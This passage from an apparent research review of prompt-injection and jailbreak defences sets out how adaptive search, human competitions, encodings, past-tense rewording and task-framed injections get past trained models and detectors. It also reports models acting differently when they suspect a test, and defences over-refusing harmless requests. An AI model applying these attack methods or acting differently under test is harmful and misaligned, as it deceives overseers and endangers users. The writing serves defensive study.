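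Google has set up a similar process for Gemini in Workspace products such as Gmail and Docs, described in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026). Google collects new attacks from its own human testers, automated searches, a rewards program for outside researchers, and public reports. Staff reproduce each attack, check whether it duplicates an earlier one and add it to a catalogue. A program called Simula then generates variants of the new attacks, much like the proliferation step in *Rapid Response*. Google uses the variants to retrain its classifiers, refine the instructions it gives to other models and train Gemini to ignore injections.

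To measure the effect, Google runs simulated attacks on its Workspace apps with and without each new defence. For the classifiers, it splits the synthetic data into training and validation sets. Both sets contain variants of the same catalogued attacks, so good results would show only that the classifiers generalise to new variants of known attacks. Gavish reports that the training has reduced the success rate of attacks on Gemini without making it less efficient at normal work, but gives no figures.

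### Success rates, attempts and safeguards

Anthropic has published more detailed success rates for its Claude models. The rates are hard to compare because they depend on the number of attempts, the software the model works in, and whether other safeguards are active. The table lists results for models released between late 2025 and July 2026.

| Model and test | Attempts | Safeguards outside the model | ASR |
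|---|---:|---|---:|
| Opus 4.5, Anthropic's browser test | 100 per environment | off | 8.0% of attacks |
| Opus 4.5, Anthropic's browser test | 100 per environment | on | 1.4% of attacks |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan's test | 1 | unclear | 4.7% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan's test | 10 | unclear | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan's test | 100 | unclear | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, coding | 200 | off | 0% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 1 | off | 17.8% |
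| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 200 | off | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 200 | on | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8, Gray Swan's test | 1 | unclear | 0.5% |
| Opus 4.8, Gray Swan's test | 15 | unclear | 5.5% |
| Opus 5, Gray Swan's test | 1 | unclear | 0.2% |
| Opus 5, Gray Swan's test | 15 | unclear | 2.0% |

The browser results come from Anthropic, whose adaptive attacker had 100 attempts in each environment. The rate is the share of individual attacks that worked, so the share of environments with at least one successful attack could be higher. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results for Opus 4.5 from Gray Swan, a security firm. VentureBeat reports the Opus 4.6 figures from Anthropic's system card. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the figures for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

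Opus 4.5 resisted a single attack more than 95% of the time, but when attackers had 100 attempts, at least one succeeded in 63% of cases. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, that figure would be above 99%. The gap suggests that some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. It also means that developers cannot calculate the attack success rate after many attempts from the rate for one, so they have to measure it.

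The software around the model matters just as much. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attack attempts in a restricted coding environment, but in a graphical interface with extended thinking, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. A low success rate in one setting is therefore poor evidence of a low rate in another, as the difference between the email and calendar tools in the Gemini study also shows.

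Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, did much better than its predecessors. Schneier quotes attack success rates at 15 attempts of 2.0% for Opus 5, 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark, the most robust model from another developer, and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* cites Anthropic's system card, which reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample, zero successes would still be compatible with a true rate of about 2%. The test also ran in Anthropic's own software, so safeguards outside the model may have contributed to the result.

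Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports that the model performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test in the card. Anthropic tested agents without the additional safeguards it uses in production, so these results describe the model itself. Anthropic also warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

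Tests of newer models may be harder to interpret. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 expressed suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. If a model is more careful when it suspects a test, its measured ASR could be lower than its ASR in real use.

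These figures show that deployed models can become much more resistant to injection, at least in the tests that developers and Gray Swan run. They don't isolate the effect of adversarial training, because successive models also differ in size, reasoning and other training. They also don't measure how closely the test attacks resemble those used in training.

### Training as one layer among several

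Developers do not rely on training alone because added safeguards can make attacks much less likely to succeed. In Anthropic's browser test, an older set of safeguards lowered the attack success rate against Opus 4.5 only from 8.0% to 7.6%, while an improved set lowered it to 1.4%. For Sonnet 4.5, a smaller model, the rate was 13.8% without safeguards, 10.8% with the old ones and 1.9% with the improved ones, which left the two models almost equally hard to attack. Safeguards did far less for Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface, where 57.1% of attacks still succeeded within 200 attempts.

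Adding a layer can also do harm. Guo and colleagues tried several simple defences around their models, such as repeating the high-ranking instruction after the untrusted text or having a second model rewrite the answer. Most of them made the original GPT-5-Mini more robust but slightly less capable. On the trained model, they added little robustness and reduced capability more, and some reduced both robustness and capability. These tests were static, though, and the output monitor did help against the human attackers and the trained attacker, so a safeguard can look worse in static tests than it is, as well as better.

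Classifiers, monitors and warnings, like adversarial training, depend on a model that an attacker may be able to fool. Other layers limit the damage even if no model detects the attack. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) describes several that protect Gemini 2.5. The software does not display images from external addresses, because an attacker could use them to send data out, and it removes suspicious links from answers. Gemini may also have to ask the user for confirmation before taking risky actions, such as deleting calendar events.

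Such rules are also faster to change than a model. According to Gavish, Google can respond to an urgent attack by editing the settings that control which tools Gemini may use in sequence or which links it may show, and train the classifiers and Gemini on variants of the attack later. But frequent requests for confirmation make an agent less useful, and users may approve them without reading. Shi and colleagues consider adversarial training necessary but not sufficient. They recommend combining it with designs such as CaMeL, which treats the model as untrusted and builds protection into the system around it.

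## Tests by attackers who adapt to the defence

Google DeepMind tested Gemini 2.5 with the same optimisers that had generated its training attacks, but an outside attacker would use whatever worked best. To test defences against such an attacker, Nasr and colleagues chose a promising method for each defence, tuned it and ran it with ample computing power. They got past twelve published defences, most of them with an ASR above 90%, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero.

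### Twelve defences and four kinds of attacker

Three of the twelve defences train the model itself. StruQ and Meta SecAlign use rule-written injections in training, and Circuit Breakers uses harmful answers. Three others only change the prompt. Spotlighting marks off part of the text with special delimiters, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted data, and RPO adds text optimised to prevent harmful answers.

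Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are detectors, separate models that screen text for attacks. The remaining two defences depend on a secret. Data Sentinel prompts a second model to repeat a hidden key while ignoring the incoming text, and treats the text as an attack if the model fails to repeat the key. MELON runs the agent twice, once with the user's request and once with a harmless one. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the call probably came from an injection.

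All the attackers repeatedly propose a prompt, score the result and use the best attempts to write the next prompts. The gradient attacker is GCG, which Nasr and colleagues ran only against RPO because they consider gradient methods unreliable for text.

The reinforcement-learning attacker is a language model without safety training. It writes a prompt, receives the target's response and a score, and revises the prompt. It has five tries per session and 32 sessions for each test case. Training then updates the attacker's weights to favour prompts that scored well, so it improves from one session to the next.

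The search attacker improves a pool of prompts without changing its weights. At each step, Gemini 2.5 Pro reads some earlier attempts and writes eight new ones, and a critic model grades the results from 1 to 10. The pool keeps different kinds of prompts so that the search doesn't narrow to one idea too early. The search stops after 800 queries to the target. The fourth kind of attacker is a human recruited through a public competition.

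Nasr and colleagues tested StruQ and Circuit Breakers only against the reinforcement-learning attacker, but tested Meta SecAlign against the search attacker and the human competitors. The benchmarks also differed, so the results can't be used to rank the defences.

The attackers also had different levels of access. GCG needs the model's parameters. The reinforcement-learning attacker needs output probabilities, because its score depends on how likely the target is to produce the forbidden text. It also received the methods section of the paper describing each defence. The search can work from the target's outputs alone. Knowing the defence can help, though. Against MELON on Llama-3.3-70B, the search succeeded 76% of the time without that knowledge and 95% with it.

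Nasr and colleagues chose not to study how much effort each attack took. They argue that a defence is not secure in the way good encryption is if an attacker with a cluster of GPUs can break it within a day, because anyone can rent the GPUs.

An attacker that optimises an automatic score may raise it without achieving anything. In one version of the StruQ test, the attacker could choose both the target phrase and the text around it. It learned to repeat a string many times, which makes almost any language model likely to continue the repetition, so the high score was not evidence of how robust StruQ is. Nasr and colleagues checked all the successful attacks by hand to rule out such cases.

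### Results for the three trained defences

Nasr and colleagues attacked StruQ using its original test, in which the attacker adds text to the data to make the model print a chosen phrase. The attack succeeded in every case they tried, though they don't give the number of cases. In StruQ's own tests, no rule-written attack had succeeded more than 2% of the time. Nasr and colleagues' successful attacks mostly impersonated system-level instructions, which neither kind of injection in StruQ's training data did.

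The attack success rate against Circuit Breakers on HarmBench was 100%. The highest rate its designers had reported there for a text attack was 23.3%, for PAIR on the Mistral version.

The search attack had an ASR of 96% against Meta SecAlign on 80 AgentDojo cases, compared with the 2% that the model's designers reported for a static template. The choice of cases explains little of this difference, because Nasr and colleagues measured only 5% with the static template themselves. But the search differs from the static test in two ways: it allows up to 800 tries instead of one, and it uses the results of earlier tries to revise the text instead of keeping it fixed.

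### The human competition

More than 500 people took part in the competition, which offered $20,000 in prizes for 40 challenges. Each challenge combined a user's task and an attacker's task from AgentDojo. Competitors wrote the injection, watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls, and revised their text as often as they liked. They did not know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defence.

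Nasr and colleagues report that competitors beat every challenge. In each of 29 scenarios that the search attacker also attempted, at least one person succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. This is good evidence that a defence can be unsafe even when a search fails to break it. It is weaker evidence that people are better attackers than programs, because it compares hundreds of people with a single run of the search. Only three competitors attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the search did better than the other two.

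The competition can't show how much any defence helped. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without PromptGuard and 23.8% with it. PromptGuard screens out suspicious text, so it is unlikely to have made the model easier to attack. The gap is more likely due to differences in who submitted and how often they resubmitted successful attacks. The competition did not include StruQ or Circuit Breakers.

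### How much protection remained

A high ASR under a generous budget shows that a defence offers no worst-case guarantee. To show that it gives no protection at all, one must also attack an undefended model with the same budget and compare the success rate and effort. Nasr and colleagues made this comparison for Meta SecAlign, a trained version of Llama-3.3-70B. They ran the search on both models, alone and with each of seven other defences added. The medians in the table include only the cases where the search succeeded.

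| Added defence | Llama, ASR | Llama, median queries | Meta SecAlign, ASR | Meta SecAlign, median queries |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 100% | 14 | 96% | 37 |
| Spotlighting | 99% | 14 | 99% | 37 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 100% | 17 | 99% | 37 |
| Protect AI | 94% | 22 | 94% | 61 |
| PIGuard | 61% | 45 | 64% | 93 |
| PromptGuard | 99% | 22 | 95% | 53.5 |
| Model Armor | 82% | 22 | 82% | 70 |
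| MELON | 95% | 13 | 84% | 77 |

Training on rule-written injections slowed the attacker down but didn't stop it. In every row, the search needed two to six times as many queries against Meta SecAlign as against ordinary Llama, but the final success rates were usually within a few points of each other.

As a rough estimate, if every query had the same independent chance of success, a median of 14 queries would imply a chance of about 4.8% per query, and a median of 37 about 1.9%. The benefit is larger against the static template, which gets one try and succeeds 35% of the time on Llama and 5% on Meta SecAlign. Nasr and colleagues conclude that Meta SecAlign "provides essentially no protection against adaptive adversaries". That is fair for an attacker with a few hundred queries, but too strong for one who gets a single attempt.

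No undefended baseline is reported for StruQ or Circuit Breakers. Since both defences failed every time, an undefended model could not have had a higher attack success rate at the same budget. But without a baseline, we can't tell how many more attempts the attacker needed because of each defence.

Extra attempts matter less when the attacker can make them in private. Meta SecAlign's weights are public, so an attacker can test attacks on their own copy, where needing 37 queries instead of 14 makes little difference. If a model is available only through a company's service, a long run of failed attacks may attract attention, and the company can block the account or fix the weakness.

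The same experiments included two commercial models with no added defence. GPT-5 Mini was harder to attack than Meta SecAlign, with an ASR of 75% and a median of 58 queries. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an ASR of 100% and a median of 13 queries, although Google DeepMind had trained Gemini 2.5 on optimised injections. There is no version of Gemini 2.5 Pro without that training to compare it with, and the search also used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write its attacks, which may have made them more effective. Still, the result is no evidence that the training made this model hard to break.

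### The case for in-loop training

Nasr and colleagues infer from these results and the history of image classifiers that training on fixed or weak attacks fails against adaptive ones. They write that only in-loop training "has been shown to yield meaningful robustness", and only within the space of attacks that the training searches.

Their experiments support the first half of this inference much better than the second. None of the three trained defences regenerates text attacks against the current model. The study did not test methods that do, such as R2D2, or methods that recompute embedding perturbations, such as CAT and MixAT. The evidence they cite for in-loop training comes from image classifiers.

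Data Sentinel came closest to an in-loop defence. Its designers fine-tuned the detector with a min-max objective to make it more sensitive to adaptive injections. Nasr and colleagues gave the target model one of two tasks, judging a text's sentiment or deciding whether it was spam, and the attacker had to make the model do the other task without triggering the detector. The attacker bypassed the defence in every case, and the redirected model was over 80% accurate on both tasks, about the same as with no defence.

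The successful attack on Data Sentinel redefined the model's task, for example by presenting sentiment as a clue to whether a message is spam, rather than ordering the model to abandon the task. This fits the view that in-loop training protects only against the kinds of attack it searches. However, Data Sentinel trains a detector around one secret prompt, so its failure is only weak evidence about in-loop training of the main model.

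### Retests of Meta SecAlign

Other researchers have since confirmed that Meta SecAlign is weak against adaptive attackers, and their results show how much the measured ASR depends on the attack. *PISmith* (2026) describes an attacker trained by reinforcement learning on only 100 question-answering examples and tested on 13 benchmarks. Against the 8B version of Meta SecAlign, three existing search methods, including PAIR and TAP, had average ASRs of 11% to 21%, which alone would suggest that the model is fairly robust. The trained attacker reached 87% with one injection per case and 100% with ten.

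*Claudini* (2026) reports a similar jump for optimised suffixes. AI agents devised new optimisation algorithms while working on other models, with no reference to prompt injection. The best of these algorithms had an ASR of 100% on the 70B version of Meta SecAlign, while the strongest older method reached 82% even with tuned settings. Meta SecAlign's designers had measured 47.1% with GCG. The tests differ in other ways, but the earlier search may have been too weak.

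A simple attack may also succeed if it takes a form that training did not cover. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) describes injections that take effect only when a later message from the user triggers them. On 2,002 AgentDojo episodes, Meta SecAlign reduced the ASR of ordinary injections from 18.7% to zero, but delayed ones still succeeded 11.8% of the time, always on the later turn. By then the injected instruction is part of the conversation history, and the latest message does come from the user. Meta SecAlign's training examples have only one turn, so they do not cover this situation.

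### A reply from the designers of StruQ and Meta SecAlign

Sizhe Chen and David Wagner, who worked on both defences, have responded with a new one in *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026). They accept that adaptive attacks beat Meta SecAlign more than 95% of the time. They attribute this to training on weak, fixed attacks and to a loss that tied the model to an insecure reference. Their co-authors include Chawin Sitawarin, who built the search attacker for Nasr and colleagues.

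The problem with the loss lies in DPO's frozen reference copy. In Meta SecAlign, both this copy and the model in training receive the input with the injection, $x_{\text{inj}}$, so the standard of comparison is a model that may already be obeying the attacker. The new loss gives the frozen copy the clean input, $x_{\text{clean}}$, instead:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SecPO}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x_{\text{inj}})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x_{\text{clean}})}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x_{\text{inj}})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x_{\text{clean}})}\right]\right)$$

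As before, $y_w$ is the answer to the user and $y_l$ the answer to the injected instruction. The reference is now an ideal model that responds to an attacked input exactly as the original model responds to the clean one.

Suppose the frozen copy gives the good answer $y_w$ a log-probability of −60 and the bad answer $y_l$ one of −20 under attack, but −20 and −120 on the clean input. Suppose also that the model in training has reached −30 and −60 under attack. DPO compares these with the frozen copy's values under attack, so the good answer has gained 30 and the bad one has lost 40. With $\beta=0.1$ the loss is about 0.001, and further training would barely change the model. The new method compares them with the frozen copy's values on the clean input, so the good answer is still 10 below its baseline and the bad one 60 above. The loss is about 7, so training continues to raise the good answer's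 probability relative to the bad one's.

Chen and colleagues generated the attacks by running PAIR inside the training loop. In each of 30 rounds per example, an attacker model proposed eight injections, the current model responded, and a judge scored the responses. The model then trained on the best of the 240 injections. This took 18 hours on 16 H200 GPUs for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They then reused the resulting injections to train a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, without searching again.

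The tests used three attackers not used in training: TAP, the attacker from *PISmith*, and a genetic search that reproduces the one Nasr and colleagues used. The table gives ASRs on 1,024 examples from SEP, with up to 800 attempts per example for TAP and the genetic search and ten for the *PISmith* attacker. The first trained column shows results for the Meta SecAlign recipe.

| Model and attacker | Undefended | Fixed attacks, DPO | Optimised attacks, DPO | Optimised attacks, SecPO |
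|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama, genetic search | 100% | 89.1% | 29.2% | 12.3% |
| Llama, TAP | 100% | 84.6% | 31.9% | 12.2% |
| Llama, *PISmith* | 98.7% | 95.1% | 23.5% | 7.0% |
| Qwen, genetic search | 100% | 93.7% | 60.9% | 13.3% |
| Qwen, TAP | 100% | 90.1% | 46.5% | 12.5% |
| Qwen, *PISmith* | 98.1% | 94.0% | 6.5% | 1.8% |

This is the best evidence so far that training on optimised injections protects a model against other optimised injections. TAP and the genetic search resemble PAIR because all three use a language model to revise prompts based on feedback. The *PISmith* attacker is less similar, because it learns by changing its own weights, and it did even worse against the trained models. Comparisons between studies need caution, because an attack with the same name can have very different success rates when the budget, benchmark and definition of success change. TAP's success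 rate was 84.6% against the 8B Meta SecAlign recipe, compared with an average of 11% in the *PISmith* paper.

Qwen withstood most attacks after training on a fixed set of injections that the search had optimised against a different model, which weakens the claim that only in-loop training works. With the older DPO loss, the fixed set helped much less against the two searches, so the choice of loss seems to matter as much as fresh attacks. The comparison adds the new loss only after the stronger attacks, so it does not show how well the loss would work without them.

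Chen and colleagues isolated the effect of the training attacks more cleanly with another training method, SecOPD. They trained Qwen with it twice, on datasets that differed only in the injections. Replacing the unoptimised injections with optimised ones lowered the genetic search's ASR from 86.7% to 34.4%. On DTaP-Bench, a static set of agent tasks with strong injections, the ASR fell from 48.4% to 15.5%.

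They also repeated the AgentDojo test of Nasr and colleagues on 80 cases, with 800 attempts each. The search succeeded on 81.3% of cases against undefended Qwen, 78.8% against Qwen trained with the Meta SecAlign recipe and 8.8% against the new model. Undefended Qwen and the SecAlign version differ by only two cases, which agrees with the finding that rule-written training gives almost no protection at this budget. The new model failed on seven cases, so its true rate could be between about 4% and 17%. A model can therefore do well on this test, so earlier defences did not fail simply because the attack was too strong for any model.

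The robustness also extended to images, although the defensive training had included none. In this test, an attacker wrote instructions onto an image and refined them over as many as 1,600 attempts. No attack succeeded against the new model, while at least 77% succeeded against the Meta SecAlign version for each of three goals. General usefulness hardly changed. The model completed 90.7% of ordinary AgentDojo tasks, compared with 89.7% before training.

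Some attacks still worked, and most of those that Chen and colleagues examined presented the attacker's action as a necessary step in the user's task, such as creating a file that must exist before a program's tests will pass. In 75 of 140 successful attacks on DTaP-Bench, the agent also completed the user's task, so the user might notice nothing wrong. On AgentDojo, a successful attack took 227 queries on average and cost $34.90.

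The designers ran these tests themselves. The attacker has an advantage because it knows the user's request and the surrounding data. But the designers left gradient attacks out of the main tests, arguing that a filter can easily catch their unreadable text, and this favours the defence. Chen and colleagues also report better robustness to GCG, but they have released the model's weights, so anyone can now try a stronger gradient attack.

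A second new defence also trains on reworded injections that succeeded. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports results for six adaptive attacks on AgentDojo. The most effective, genetic search, succeeded in 7.5% of cases on a 4B Qwen model and 5.0% on an 8B Llama model. Successful attacks on the Qwen model needed a median of 19 iterations, compared with 11 for Meta SecAlign. Two groups have thus kept attack success rates on AgentDojo below 10% against attackers who search against the defended model, which no defence trained only on fixed templates has matched.

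### Other adaptive tests

Two studies reached similar conclusions about earlier defences before Nasr and colleagues did. Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, attacked eight injection defences and succeeded more than half the time against each. Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, had people attack jailbreak defences through whole conversations. These attacks had an ASR above 70% against defences that automated single-prompt attacks had beaten less than 10% of the time. The models are now old, but tests should still include whole conversations, because a model can refuse a request made all at once and grant it after several harmless-looking steps.

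Attacks on more recent models also succeed more often when the attacker can try again. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) built 21 scenarios in which a model does a job such as assessing a conference paper or drafting replies to support tickets. An attacker model controls one part of the input and has up to 15 rounds to cause a specified failure. The attacker remembers earlier rounds, but the defender starts each round with no memory of them. The table gives the share of 315 contests that the attacker had won by each round.

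| Rounds allowed | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |

If testing had stopped after one round, all three models would have appeared nearly perfect. The attacks' success rates were still rising at round 15, when Jain and colleagues stopped to limit computation. The exact values depend on how one scores success. A broader rule raises the total from 108 to 152 wins out of 945, and their conference abstract gives a range of 8.3% to 19.0% after 15 rounds instead of 7.9% to 16.8%.

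### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds is

$$P_n=1-(1-p)^n$$

A low ASR per attempt gives little protection when an attacker can easily make many attempts. With $p=0.01$, the defence stops 99% of attempts, but the attacker succeeds at least once in 100 attempts with probability 63%, and at least once in 500 with probability 99%.

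Real attempts are not independent, and the formula can be wrong in either direction. It overestimates the attacker's chances when some cases are much harder than others. Suppose half of all cases have a 2% chance of success per attempt and the other half cannot be broken at all. The average is still 1%, but after 500 attempts the attacker has broken about 50% of cases instead of 99%. In general, if $p$ varies between cases,

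$$1-\mathbb{E}\big[(1-p)^n\big]\ \le\ 1-\big(1-\mathbb{E}[p]\big)^n$$

so differences in difficulty can only lower the overall rate, as they probably did in Gray Swan's 100-attempt test of Claude Opus 4.5. Sending the same failed prompt again, or a close copy of it, also adds little, because it will usually fail for the same reason.

Attackers win more often when they can learn from earlier attempts. In the contests run by Jain and colleagues, the attacker won 0.3% of the time in the first round, averaged over the three defenders. Fifteen independent attempts at that rate would win 4.7% of contests, but the attackers won 11.4%. In a separate experiment on three scenarios, with 15 attempts each, attackers who could see their earlier attempts and the defender's replies won 13 of 36 contests, while attackers who could not see them won none.

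The defender can also adapt if it is given the earlier rounds. This lowered the attacker's success rate from 57.4% to 31.5% when the attacker's instructions stayed the same. An attacker can prevent this by opening a new session for each attempt, unless the company running the model links the sessions.

Finally, an attacker who needs hundreds of attempts to find a successful injection can often reuse it against other people whose assistants run on the same model. Jain and colleagues replayed the inputs from 62 successful contests in new sessions. The inputs worked again in 67.2% of trials on the same model and in 11.8% of trials on the other two models.

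## Why robustness to known attacks may not carry over

Even the defences that held up best under adaptive search failed against some injections written to look like a step in the user's task. Researchers explain such failures in several ways, each implying a different remedy. More examples can fill a gap in the training data, but more of the same kind won't help a model that has learned the wrong cue, or one that resists only in the opening words of its answer.

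### Requests that safety training missed

A language model first learns from an enormous collection of text, then goes through safety training on a much smaller and less varied set. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) argue in *Jailbroken* that safety training therefore doesn't cover everything the model can do. If a harmful request is in a form that the model understands but that safety training didn't include, the model may answer it. They call this mismatched generalisation.

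One of Wei and colleagues' tests used Base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters and digits. With both the request and the answer in Base64, GPT-4 complied with 34% of 32 harmful requests, compared with 3% in plain English. The less capable GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with only 3% in Base64, and its answer was unclear in 91% of cases, apparently because it could not read the encoding. GPT-4 was therefore vulnerable to this attack because of its extra ability. Wei and colleagues conclude that making models larger won't close such gaps by itself, since safety training has to keep up with each new ability.

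They also describe a conflict that wider coverage would not remove. Developers train models both to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can word a jailbreak so that refusing would mean disobeying a harmless-looking instruction.

Anthropic had apparently trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role-play. In tests, role-play attacks never succeeded against it, including one that worked on 75% of requests to GPT-4. Other attacks worked on up to 84% of requests to Claude, and for every request, at least one of 28 attacks worked. Claude also refused a harmless control request written as role-play, which suggests that it had learned to reject the role-play format more than harmful content.

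An ordinary change of grammar can have the same effect as an exotic encoding. *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2024) used GPT-3.5 Turbo to turn 100 harmful requests into questions about how people did such things in the past. Each request got up to 20 rewordings, and the attack counted as successful if any of them worked. The table gives the attack success rates according to two judge models. The Llama judge counted an answer as a success only if it contained specific harmful details.

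| Model | Direct request, GPT-4 judge | Past tense, GPT-4 judge | Past tense, Llama judge | Future tense, GPT-4 judge |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3 8B | 0% | 27% | 9% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 25% | 5% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 65% | 61% |
| R2D2 | 23% | 98% | 56% | 94% |
| o1-mini | 3% | 84% | 50% | 45% |
| o1-preview | 2% | 78% | 50% | 56% |

Training R2D2 on GCG suffixes generated during training gave it little protection against requests rephrased as past-tense questions. GPT-4o is another example of how a model can improve against a known attack without becoming robust in general. According to the Llama judge, GCG suffixes computed on another model worked on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo but only 1% of requests to the newer GPT-4o. Past-tense questions worked on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo and 65% of requests to GPT-4o.

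Adding the missing examples to training helped. Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on past-tense versions of 50 requests, each paired with a refusal, and tested it on 50 others. When these examples made up 2% of the training data and ordinary conversations made up the rest, the ASR fell from 74% to 24%, while refusals of borderline harmless requests rose from 3% to 6%. At 5%, the ASR was zero, but the model refused 22% of the borderline harmless requests, and at 30% it refused 61%. Andriushchenko and Flammarion give no future-tense results for the fine-tuned models, so the experiment shows only that developers can train a model to resist an attack that is already known.

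Addepalli, Yerram and colleagues (2024), in *Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically Related Natural Prompts?*, looked for such gaps more widely. A model without safety training wrote harmful answers to each of 100 requests, and GPT-4o then wrote about 1,000 questions per request that would lead to those answers. Neither model was told to get round a defence or saw the target's replies. GPT-4o had complied with none of the original requests, but at least one question worked for 89% of them, and for 82% on GPT-4. With the same number of plain paraphrases, the figures were 67% and 41%.

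On average, only about 36 of the 1,000 questions for each request worked on GPT-4o. Its safety training had carried over to more than 96% of the related wordings, but an attacker who tried enough of them could still succeed on almost every request.

A question written from an answer may ask for something different from the original request. But on GPT-3.5 Turbo, the attack success rate stayed close to 80% when Addepalli and colleagues counted only questions fairly close in meaning to the original. They suggest training on such questions but did not test this. Distributional Adversarial Training, which also generates prompts from harmful answers, made models more robust to prompts produced that way.

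The best reply to this explanation is that refusal training does generalise in some directions. Andriushchenko and Flammarion cite studies in which refusals learned in English carried over to other languages. They suggest that a model represents the same request similarly in every language, but differently when the tense changes. If so, there may be few enough blind spots for developers to find and patch. But models from five companies shared the past-tense weakness, so developers evidently miss even simple ones sometimes. These models all date from 2024 or earlier, so their results don't show how current models handle the same rewordings.

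### Surface cues in the training attacks

A model trained on plenty of examples can also learn the wrong thing. If all the injections in the training data share an incidental feature, the model can lower its loss by ignoring anything with that feature. The first SecAlign model, for example, learned to ignore whatever instruction came last.

A model that recognises the usual wording of attacks and a model that checks where an instruction comes from will both ignore an ordinary injection, so testing on more injections won't necessarily tell them apart. In *The Illusion of Role Separation*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) distinguished the two by moving the suspicious sentence. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on data modelled on instruction-hierarchy training. In each test, the system message forbade a certain kind of request, such as one for specific investment advice, and the user made such a request.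 A sentence lifting the restriction appeared either in the system message, which has the authority to lift it, or in the user's message, which does not.

The fine-tuned model refused 99.8% of the time when the sentence was in the user's message and 99.2% when it was in the system message. Before fine-tuning, the figures were 100% and 74%. The test used only 50 samples, and refusing isn't clearly wrong when the system message imposes a rule and then lifts it, since that is an odd thing for a system message to do. Still, training on the hierarchy should have made the model more sensitive to the source of the sentence, but made it less sensitive.

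Wang and colleagues then trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on about 2,300 examples that contained no attacks. Each system message set a task, and each user message could be read either as data for that task or as a new instruction. The correct answer always treated it as data. The trained model resisted many real attacks from online games in which players try to trick a model into revealing a secret or granting access. But when they swapped the contents of the system and user messages, the output hardly changed, because the model had learned to obey certain kinds of task whichever message they came in.

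The table gives the share of attacks that the model resisted before and after different kinds of training.

| Attack set | Before training | First training set | Swapped examples added | First training set with position gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gandalf, summarisation | 10% | 90% | 94% | 85% |
| Gandalf, ignore | 0% | 86% | 94% | 94% |
| Tensor Trust, extraction | 4% | 33% | 96% | 62% |
| Tensor Trust, hijacking | 4% | 33% | 72% | 37% |

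Adding swapped examples made the model much more robust, but it then relied on a different cue, treating the text nearest the beginning of the prompt as the instruction. On one kind of attack it answered correctly every time, but its accuracy fell below 50% when Wang and colleagues put general remarks before the real instruction. To test whether the content of the remarks caused the drop, they inserted empty tokens instead, and in another test changed only the numbers that encode each token's position. The model became less reliable in both cases, so distance from the beginning was enough to cause the failure.

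In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for similar cues in StruQ and SecAlign models. They put two harmless exam questions in one prompt and counted a refusal whenever they could not extract an answer. The table gives refusal rates on questions from MMLU.

| Model | First question | Second question |
|---|---:|---:|
| Llama-3, undefended | 0.5% | 4.0% |
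| Llama-3, StruQ | 6.0% | 90.0% |
| Llama-3, SecAlign | 3.5% | 34.0% |
| Mistral, undefended | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| Mistral, StruQ | 2.4% | 62.2% |
| Mistral, SecAlign | 1.1% | 89.6% |

The Llama results are poor evidence of a shortcut. The second question was in the prompt's data field, and both defences train the model not to follow instructions there, so leaving it unanswered may be the intended behaviour. The Mistral results are stronger evidence because both questions were in the instruction field. In a further test with five questions per prompt, the undefended Mistral model kept responding throughout, while the StruQ version's response rate dropped sharply from the second question on.

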